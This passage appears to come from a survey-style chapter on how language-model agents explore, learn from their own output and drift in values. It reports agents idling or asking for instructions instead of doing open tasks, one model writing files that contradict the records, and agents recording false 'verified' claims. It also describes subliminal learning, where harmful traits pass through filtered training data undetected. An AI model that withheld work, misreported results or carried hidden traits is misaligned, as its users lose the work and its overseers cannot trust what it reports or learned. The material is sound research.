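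Agent 7 knew the trick with the rock but was still one of the weakest tower builders. Its notes included a false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and an instruction to throw them instead. After the researchers erased both, it built taller towers.

These edits are good evidence of cause, because the weights, the task and the rest of the notes stayed the same. But the researchers edited the notes of only three agents, chosen for what their notes contained. The five runs with each version retest a single agent's history, so they don't show how often thirty hours of free exploration would produce notes like these.

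### The agent that never climbed

Agent 12 was the only agent that never recorded how to combine a jump with a move, which is how the others got onto the platforms. It never stood on a platform, either in the thirty hours or in the four tasks. It wrote in its knowledge file that a jump lifted it by about two centimetres and was useless for climbing, whereas Agent 9 recorded a jump of more than six metres. Agent 12 may have measured its height just after take-off or after landing.

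The agent had marked the claim as "verified", which the file's template defined as tested and to be trusted. Later it added that climbing was "a dead end" and that it shouldn't waste time trying. This note is a written learning trap, and a stronger one than the cup robot's low estimate for the cellar, because it also included an instruction to stop looking. The researchers didn't erase the note and run the agent again, so we don't know that it would have climbed without it, and an agent that likes drawing on the ground has little reason to climb anyway.

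Other agents corrected their mistakes when they happened to try the same task again. Agent 9 had recorded that the rock could not be placed, then tried from a greater height and succeeded. Agent 10 believed that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried fifty cycles, which its program reported had taken 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that it had mostly been catching the blocks just after throwing them. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Agent 10 discovered its error because it overrated its juggling and so kept doing it, whereas Agent 12 underrated its jump and did not keep trying it.

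### Whether the agents were curious or just capable

Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with the same model, but with a much shorter system prompt and without the file that described the earlier agents as curious. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

The agents' values may still have affected what they explored. Training may already have made the model inclined to explore, in which case it would have done so without the file. The shorter version also kept the knowledge file's template, which included instructions to write down hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. That is practically an instruction to experiment. With five agents and a fixed list of activities, a moderate change could also easily go unnoticed.

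Changing the model had a much larger effect. Five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 received the same curiosity file and full instructions but did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. Among Claude models, the smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also played less than Opus 4.7 over ten hours, according to a language model's ratings of their activity.

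But these models differ in ability as well as in what they favour, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 also ran in different coding assistants. Only Claude agents took the four tasks, so the results don't show whether the GPT-5.5 agents were unable to build towers or chose not to. The evidence that values steer experience is weaker than the evidence that notes carry skills. The memory edits changed what an agent believed, and the one experiment that changed only its instructions showed no clear effect. A better test would take one model, describe some copies as curious and others as cautious and fond of order, let them all explore the island, and then give them the same tasks.

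### Agents that read and do nothing else

In another setting, most agents did very little when they could choose what to do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models folders of invented public-service records, such as proposals for a city budget or a hospital's staffing tables. The folders contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. In the open-ended runs, the prompt told the agent to do what it wanted, told it to explore and decide what to do, or told it that it had no assigned task.

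The agents looked at the records in 96.9 per cent of these 1,800 runs. But 80.3 per cent of the runs were idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. Agents spent more than a quarter of all turns in the study rereading files, although nothing in the folders could change unless the agent changed it. When the prompt instead asked for a short summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, but only half of the agents read the records first.

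The best reply is that waiting was often reasonable, because altering public records without being asked is riskier than stacking cubes, and the agents couldn't ask anyone. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the researchers still counted it as inactive. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested only with a prompt telling it to see what needed doing, dealt with at least one of the open issues in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with 3.1 per cent for the other nine models. However, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35 per cent of its runs.

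This reply explains much of the result but not all of it. In 51.7 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote nothing and gave no reason, neither asking for instructions nor saying that the files should be left alone. The differences between models also look like lasting dispositions. The share of runs in which a model produced a file or set itself a task ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, though the most productive model, Apertus-8B, mostly wrote filler. The models ranked in much the same order when the folder was almost empty (rank correlation 0.79).

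People who deploy agents may prefer ones that wait. Kozachek and Srivastava report that their university chose Mistral Small to advise applicants, although it was one of the least productive models in the test, because none of its files contained filler or contradicted the records. Such choices favour agents that gather little experience of their own.

### Whether sampling can amount to curiosity

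Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that even busy agents like those on the island explore by chance. Their starting point is that the model's parameters θ stay fixed. Making the output more random, searching over several answers or enlarging the memory changes how the agent samples from the model or what input the model receives, but not the function that turns input into predictions.

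They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions, plus a fifth if nobody tells it what to investigate. They also propose a behavioural test of each of the first four conditions, for use on systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The table compares these tests with what happened on the island.

| Condition | Proposed test | Evidence from the island |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond | Score the agent's predictions before it acts | Agents sometimes made predictions, but nobody scored them |
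| Improve the predictions through interaction | Errors on new cases fall more than in an agent without the observations | Indirect: experienced agents did better on three of four tasks |
| Choose actions in order to learn | Of two equally useful actions, the agent prefers the more informative, until the curiosity signal is removed | Some revealing experiments; no clear change without the curiosity file |
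| Keep the improvement | It survives a reset that keeps the notes but not one that also wipes them | Skills survived hourly resets, and one skill went when its notes did |
| Choose what to investigate | None | Agents set their own projects |

According to the paper, a memory alone is not enough. Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent, saved many useful programs for later, but it had no component that scored its predictions, so it couldn't choose actions for what they would teach it. The paper says that WorldLLM, by contrast, meets the first four conditions with its weights fixed. It keeps a set of hypotheses in plain language, revises them as results come in, and tends to choose actions whose results it predicts badly.

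The strongest objection to their argument is that fixed weights do little to show that an agent can't learn. Dyna-Q's program never changes either, yet Dyna-Q learns about its maze by updating its table. In the island agents, θ corresponds to the program and the notes to the table. Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this. They allow the predictions to be stored in a memory and grant that a model that predicts better as its context fills up can meet the first two conditions.

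The disagreement is therefore about the third condition. When agent 9 threw a block while falling, it chose an action whose result would count for or against its explanation, and that choice is hard to attribute to chance. But one well-designed experiment doesn't show a general preference for informative actions, and no island experiment let agents choose between an informative action and an equally useful uninformative one. Even an agent that preferred the informative action might value information only as a means to something else. Such agents don't seem to explore only by chance, but the experiments haven't shown that they are curious by this definition.

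### From weak explorers to strong ones

Older and smaller agents did explore badly, and researchers have some idea why. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on an 8-billion-parameter language model in a simulated online shop. Agents trained only on human demonstrations never went to the next page of results, went back or returned to the home page. These actions made up 0.1 per cent of the actions in the demonstrations. Adding reinforcement learning, or corrections from a stronger model, raised their share of the agents' actions to about 1 per cent at most.

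A demonstration by someone who already knows what to buy omits exploration. An agent trained on such demonstrations rarely explores, so reinforcement learning has almost no exploration to reward. Guan and colleagues got better results by training on a stronger model's examples, which included false starts and backtracking. In 2026, Leon Engländer and colleagues described another weakness, in which agents came across useful information but failed to act on it.

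The strongest recent agents do much better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100 per cent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported.

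These scores depend heavily on what the agent can remember. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6 per cent when the test setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a similar setup for its perfect score and scored about 70 per cent without it. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An agent that explores well can therefore still score low because it forgets what it found.

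*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured learning over repeated attempts at 20 new text games. The games have hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row, with their weights fixed. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface. The table shows players' best and mean scores on a common scale, averaged over all games.

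| Player | Best score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |

The top people did reach higher peaks than any agent, as the researchers conclude, but the researchers picked the best person separately for each game after seeing the scores. If 25 equally good players differed only by luck, and their scores were normally distributed, the best would still finish almost two standard deviations above the average. The agents' figures are averages over three trials, with no such selection. The leading agents beat the average of the best five people on both measures.

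The software around the model also affected the scores. Claude Opus 5's best score was 74.5 in OpenCode, a general coding assistant, and 81.8 in Claude Code, so even these scores don't measure the model's ability alone.

The players' behaviour is better evidence that agents explore less widely than people. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the similarity between consecutive attempts averaged 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the top three people. After a worse attempt, these people set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. Agents stayed with a strategy that worked fairly well more often than people did. Some of the exploration in the logs was deliberate. In a game about a king's taste in food, Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next, but GPT-5 Mini in one run kept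 choosing dishes by their position on the menu.

As on the island, some agents trapped themselves. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. After one combination failed, the new instructions ruled out many others that the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. Kimi K3 did better when it kept the full record of earlier attempts than when it used EvoTest or three other methods that condense experience into lessons, rules or routines. But Claude Opus 5 scored higher with EvoTest than with the full record.

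Li and colleagues suggest that agents could link each rule to the attempts behind it so that they can revise it later. This would have helped in the gem game, where one failed attempt was clearly too little evidence to rule out so many others. It might not have helped agent 12, whose note about jumping already included the measurement it was based on, because the agent would still have needed a reason to jump again.

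## Models trained on data they generate

The island agents' experience did not change their weights, so the researchers could undo what an agent had learned by deleting lines from its notes. A habit is much harder to remove once developers have trained the model on text that contains it. Self-generated data are training examples that a model, or an earlier version of it, has written or acted out. The model's tendencies determine which examples it produces, and a filter or score then determines which of them change its weights.

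### Who writes the examples and who judges them

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced one of the simplest methods, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. The model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning. If it gets a question wrong, it can try again with the right answer as a hint. The developers train the model only on reasoning that ends in the right answer, then repeat the process with the improved model. Because they check only the final answer, the model may also learn any habits that happen to accompany correct answers.

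Many tasks, such as writing a letter of apology, have no answer key. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues built self-rewarding models, which write several answers to each request and score them. Training then makes the model favour the answers it scored highest over those it scored lowest, so its current values set the standard for its own training. The same weights produce both the answers and the scores, so training can also change how the model scores later answers.

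In Absolute Zero, from Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), the model also sets its own tasks. It writes short programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and ordinary software runs the programs to check the answers. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. The reward is 0.9 for a puzzle it solves one time in ten and 0.1 for one it solves nine times in ten. The model therefore chooses what it practises, but it does not decide which answers are correct.

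The most common method is reinforcement learning on sampled attempts. The model tries each problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Unlike STaR, this method uses failures as well as successes. When the checker is an answer key or a set of software tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

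| Method | Who sets the tasks | Whose standard filters the answers |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | Answer key |
| Self-rewarding models | Mostly people or another model | The model's own scores |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Software that runs the programs |
| Reinforcement learning on sampled attempts | Usually people | Usually an answer key or software tests |

Self-generated data can also reach a model without any such plan. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only these enlarged pictures. A later image model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from its predecessor's output, filtered by users' choices.

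### How a small preference takes over

Let p be the share of a model's answers that have a certain style. The filter accepts a share a of the answers in this style and a share b of all others. If the next model reproduces the mix of accepted answers exactly, then

new p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The share of all other answers has the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one share by the other to get the odds:

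new odds = old odds × a/b

Each round multiplies the odds of a style by its relative acceptance rate.

For example, suppose a tenth of a model's answers start by praising the question, and the filter accepts 60 per cent of these but 50 per cent of the rest. The odds of an answer starting with praise are 1 to 9 at first and grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each round. After one round, the share of such answers rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent, which few people would notice. It passes half in round 13 and reaches 91 per cent after round 25.

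Only the ratio of the acceptance rates matters, so a strict filter that accepts 6 per cent of answers in one style and 5 per cent in the other has the same effect as a looser filter with the same ratio. It also doesn't matter whether the judge rewards praise itself or careful answers just happen to begin with it. But if the model never writes in a style, the odds of that style are zero and stay zero. STaR restarts training from the original model each round, but the odds still compound because the examples come from the latest model.

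Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general result. In their model, a person sees K samples and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward according to the person's taste. If K is very large, each round multiplies the odds between two samples by e raised to the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0.18 gives a factor of about 1.2, as in the example. The effect is weaker when K is smaller.

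Suppose the next model trains only on the chosen samples and learns their distribution perfectly. The average of e^r then rises each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (largest e^r)

The average reward therefore keeps rising as long as the samples differ in reward. In the limit, only the samples with the highest reward among those the first model could produce are left, in the same relative proportions as at the start. For very large K, t rounds of this process have the same effect as training on the reward directly with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the first model. So repeated selection trains a model towards people's preferences even if nobody writes down a reward or intends to train on one.

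Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round it made 50,000 pictures, and the filter kept 2,500. When the filter favoured aeroplanes, the model's output collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds. In another test, the filter favoured pictures that an image classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the label. The proportions of the ten kinds still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some kinds than for others.

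### Diluting the loop with fresh data

Data from outside the loop can prevent a style from taking over completely. In the praising-style example, suppose part of each round's training data comes from a fixed source in which 10 per cent of the answers have this style. The style then settles at the level where its share is the same after a round as before it.

| Fresh data in each round | Final share of the style |
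|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 12% |

A small amount of fresh data leaves room for other styles but hardly reduces the effect of the filter's preference. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the fresh data if selected samples make up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of samples to choose from. With four pictures to choose from, the limit is a quarter. A higher share may also be safe. When selected samples made up a third of the data in their test, the ten kinds of picture stayed in roughly equal proportions, although the average reward still rose before levelling off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a model when some of the people choosing the samples deliberately choose badly.

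The judges' taste may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the users who judge a model's output gradually come to like whatever it mostly produces. If the model trains only on the samples they choose, almost any kind of output can take over, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' taste. With enough fresh data, the system settles in the same state wherever it starts.

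A self-rewarding model might follow the same pattern without any users, if training on the answers it rates highest made it rate them even higher. That would be a form of value lock-in, and small initial differences could determine which values the model ended up with. Wei and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case directly, since they treat the judge and the model as separate.

### Model collapse

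A model that trains only on its own output can lose variety even when no filter or judge selects among its answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare kind, and the developers draw 1,000 answers to train the next model. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none is of the rare kind. If the next model copies its data exactly, that kind is permanently lost. The other kinds become more or less common by chance in each round and can disappear in the same way, until eventually only one is left.

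Ilia Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of variety model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, they distinguish an early stage, when rare cases disappear, from a late stage, when the output varies little and no longer resembles the original data. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own text. By the ninth generation, its continuation of a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

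Ferbach and colleagues give a condition under which real data prevent collapse when there is no filter. Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data, and let ε be the distance between the real data and the best model that the network could represent. A model that starts close enough to this best version returns to it if ε is small enough and

λ < α / (2Lε)

where α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from its best version, and L measures how much this depends on the particular example. The more closely the network can match the real data, the more synthetic data it can tolerate. An earlier theorem by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues covered mixtures with at most a third synthetic data. Both assume unlimited examples, though, so they leave out the sampling losses described above.

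Keeping old data also helps. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied a simple prediction problem in which each model generates the next model's data. The error grew without limit when each new dataset replaced the last, but stayed bounded when the researchers added each new dataset to the earlier ones. A large archive works somewhat like a replay buffer, since it holds examples that the current model would no longer produce.

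### Problems that produce no learning signal

Reinforcement learning on sampled attempts uses failures too, but it can learn only from differences between attempts. A standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out how it works. The model makes a group of G attempts at a problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

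advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a lone success has a stronger effect than one of four. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, a tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

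If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight attempts has a 99 per cent chance of including both successes and failures, which it needs to provide a training signal. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.01⁸ − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077, so only about 8 per cent of groups provide a signal. Even if training returns to the problem ten times, there is a 45 per cent chance that all 80 attempts fail. Groups of 64 would provide a signal 47 per cent of the time, but each would take eight times as much compute.

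The model thus learns mainly from problems it already solves sometimes. Policy-gradient methods also learn rare actions slowly, as described earlier. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes another weakness in GRPO, which gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. A wrong turn that the model later corrects therefore gets as much credit as the correction.

Cai and colleagues got past the barrier by adding a small number of solutions that the model had not generated itself. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty problems and then went back to ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points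 under GRPO alone.

### Entropy collapse

As training favours successful attempts, the attempts become more alike. Researchers measure this by the entropy of the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word). A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has 0.08 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy to a very low level during training. It reports that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely when the collapse was more severe.

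Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the test score R and the entropy H in their experiments followed a simple curve:

R = −a e^H + b

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The score rises as entropy falls, so the model becomes more accurate as its outputs become less varied. Entropy can't go below zero, where e^H is 1, so the score can't exceed b − a.

Entropy falls fastest when the model already prefers the tokens with high advantages. If a token with a probability of 90 per cent gets a positive advantage, training raises that probability closer to 100. If the probability were 1 per cent, raising it would make the model less certain. "Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models" finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse in entropy, and proposes changing their weight in training as a remedy.

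Simpler remedies work less well. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a fixed entropy term to the training objective isn't enough either.

Entropy collapse also reduces what the model can learn later. If all eight attempts at a problem are nearly the same, they will probably all succeed or all fail, and the group will provide no training signal.

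### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 10 per cent, and its pass@100 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@100 falls to 50 per cent.

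Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models they were trained from solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models weren't just guessing, since the researchers found that one of them had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 hard problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time. They conclude that the base model sets the limit for current methods, and that a model can go beyond it by training on a stronger model's solutions.

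*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the lost problems to training that settles on a wrong approach before the model has sampled a correct one, which can happen when correct attempts are rare. This is a learning trap in which the abandoned option is a way of solving a problem.

Later results are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result was still a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which one base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Training can therefore increase the number of problems a model can solve, at least within a realistic number of attempts.

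This growth can happen without new abilities. A strategy that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will almost never succeed in 1,024 attempts, but if training raises its success rate to one in 100, it will almost always succeed at least once. Cheng and colleagues prove that changes in how often a model uses its existing strategies can explain both gains and losses in coverage. When a strategy works on the training problems, the model learns to use it more often, including on similar problems where it fails.

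Across 16 answers to each question, the trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to call these strategies new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

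Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions their training started from. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the apparent change in scores came from finishing within the limit. With enough room to finish, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the score, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. However, the starting models had already learned to reason at length, often from a stronger model's solutions, so further training may have had less to add.

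In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual token choices that explain why an RL-trained model outperforms its base model. They had a small base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3 per cent. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised it to 13.2 per cent.

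At least some of these few choices differed from the base model's preferences. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token at the same positions, after the same opening, pass@1 was only 14.7 per cent. Another method, which makes the base model's likely answers even likelier, brought no consistent gain on these problems. Selection by reward therefore does more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. The mixed solutions also kept more variety. In 256 attempts, they solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

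Most of this evidence suggests that ordinary training runs mainly redirect abilities the model already has, and often narrow the range of problems it can solve. It doesn't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. The models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs for only 200 steps. Some researchers report that much longer training expands what a model can solve. An agent that keeps learning from its own attempts needs this range, because it can't earn reward for a solution it no longer produces.

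### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in a strict format. They then trained the same original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this "student" named owls about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. For comparison, they also trained students on numbers from a "teacher" that had not been given the instruction.

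The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and when the data was computer code or mathematical reasoning. Harmful tendencies could also pass to the student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither manual inspection nor language-model detectors could reliably find the trait in the data.

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for owls is w₁ and the number it writes is w₁ + w₂, with both weights starting at 0. We make a teacher by raising w₁ to 1, which gives it a preference for owls and, as a side effect, makes it write 1 instead of 0. We then train a student, a fresh copy of the original model, to write 1. Training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, which makes the number correct but also gives the student a preference for owls of 0.5.

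This works only if the student's liking for owls depends on its weights in the same way as the teacher's. If the student's liking were w₁ − w₂, the same training would leave that liking at zero. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for neural networks. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

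Experiments with different models support this condition. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both started from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026, states the condition more broadly, as teacher and student needing the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. Nature Asia notes in its summary of the study that the mechanism remains unclear and that traits like a favourite animal are very simple.

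Follow-up work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models, mainly Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. In their tests, preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

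The instructions at the start of the model's input also mattered. When the researchers trained and tested a Qwen student at rank 32 with the same opening instructions, it mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal, up from 8.9 per cent before training. When they left these instructions out of the test, the figure was only 12.9 per cent. With a different set of instructions in both training and testing, it reached 97.9 per cent at rank 8. Nief and colleagues also report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues had eliminated the effect by excluding from training the few tokens that teacher and student would have predicted differently.

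These results don't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of one small step but not its size or the effect of thousands of larger steps. But they make it unlikely that a model always picks up every preference of the model whose output it trains on. Nief and colleagues could not test how far their explanation applies to the strong effects in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

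When a model trains on its own earlier output, the model that wrote the data and the model that learns from it automatically meet the condition of sharing a base model. Suppose developers tell a model to be cheerful while it writes arithmetic practice problems, then train the original model on those problems without the instruction. The original model might pick up some of the cheerfulness, even if none of it shows in the text. The formula for filtering can't predict this, because it tracks only features that affect whether the filter accepts an answer. If a filter accepts numbers from an owl-loving model exactly as often as numbers from other models, the relative acceptance rate is 1, but the preference for owls can still pass to the model trained on those numbers.

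## How experience changes what an agent values

When a student model starts to name owls as its favourite animal after training on lists of numbers, its preference has changed but its knowledge of the world is much as it was. Ordinary experience tends to change both at once, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent behaves differently because it now favours something else or because it has found a better way to get what it already favoured.

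### What counts as value drift

An agent's choices depend on what it expects to happen and on how much it favours each result. For an agent that weighs its options, we can write this as

rating of action a = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

where P(o|a) is the probability that the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is how strongly its decisions favour that outcome. Experience can change the rating through either factor. Value drift is a change in the ranking that U gives. There must be two outcomes, x and y, such that the agent would pick x before the experience and y after it, with the same outside instructions both times and with either outcome certain if chosen. Making the outcomes certain removes the agent's beliefs about how to reach them from the comparison.

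Suppose a household robot prefers cups to plates. The table shows which it would take after various changes if its owner offered it one of each.

| What changed | Example | Cup or plate? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | It learns that the cellar holds ten cups and starts going there | Cup |
| Skill | It learns to open the cellar door | Cup |
| Concept | It learns to tell china cups from paper ones and prefers china | Cup |
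| Outside instructions | The owner writes "collect plates" | Plate, until the owner deletes the line |
| Value drift | After a year of carrying mostly plates, it picks plates under its old instructions | Plate |

The owner's line changes the robot's current values, but the change doesn't come from the robot's experience. If the robot wrote "plates are better" in its own notes after a run of good evenings, that would be value drift, even though the owner could undo it just as easily. The new preference for china is a borderline case because the robot had no preference between china and paper before it could tell them apart, so no earlier preference was reversed.

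*peligrietzer's shortform* describes a harder case, in which peligrietzer tried taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The reward strengthened the habit of taking the drug, but peligrietzer also learned that doing so had consequences that conflicted with an existing value, and ended up disinclined to do it again. By the definition above, the change that decided peligrietzer's behaviour was a change of belief. If there was any value drift, it was the slight new pull towards the drug, so values and behaviour moved in opposite directions. peligrietzer concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely without much danger to its values, because reinforcement is gradual. This is one person's report, and the protection works only if the agent notices the bad consequences before it has had the reward many times.

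The definition cannot be applied to some agents. The cup robot, for example, has a single value estimate for each room that combines what the robot expects to find there with how much it favours those things, so there is no separate U to compare.

*Value drift threat models* uses the term "value drift" more broadly, for any case where an agent extends its values to strange situations by something other than its own considered endorsement. A rapid, permanent change of surroundings is enough to cause it. This is a real danger, but it can happen without the agent reversing its ranking of any two outcomes, because the agent may never have had to choose between them before.

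### Whether an agent comes to seek its reward

A robot that earns reward for cups might come to value cups, kitchens or the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward is unlikely to become a trained agent's main aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

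His argument starts from what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, an action a in situation s changes the weights by

change = step size × (R − b) × slope of log π(a|s)

where R is the reward that followed, b is the baseline, and the slope is the direction in which the action becomes likelier fastest. Reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how far the weights move, and the policy can be very successful without representing it at all.

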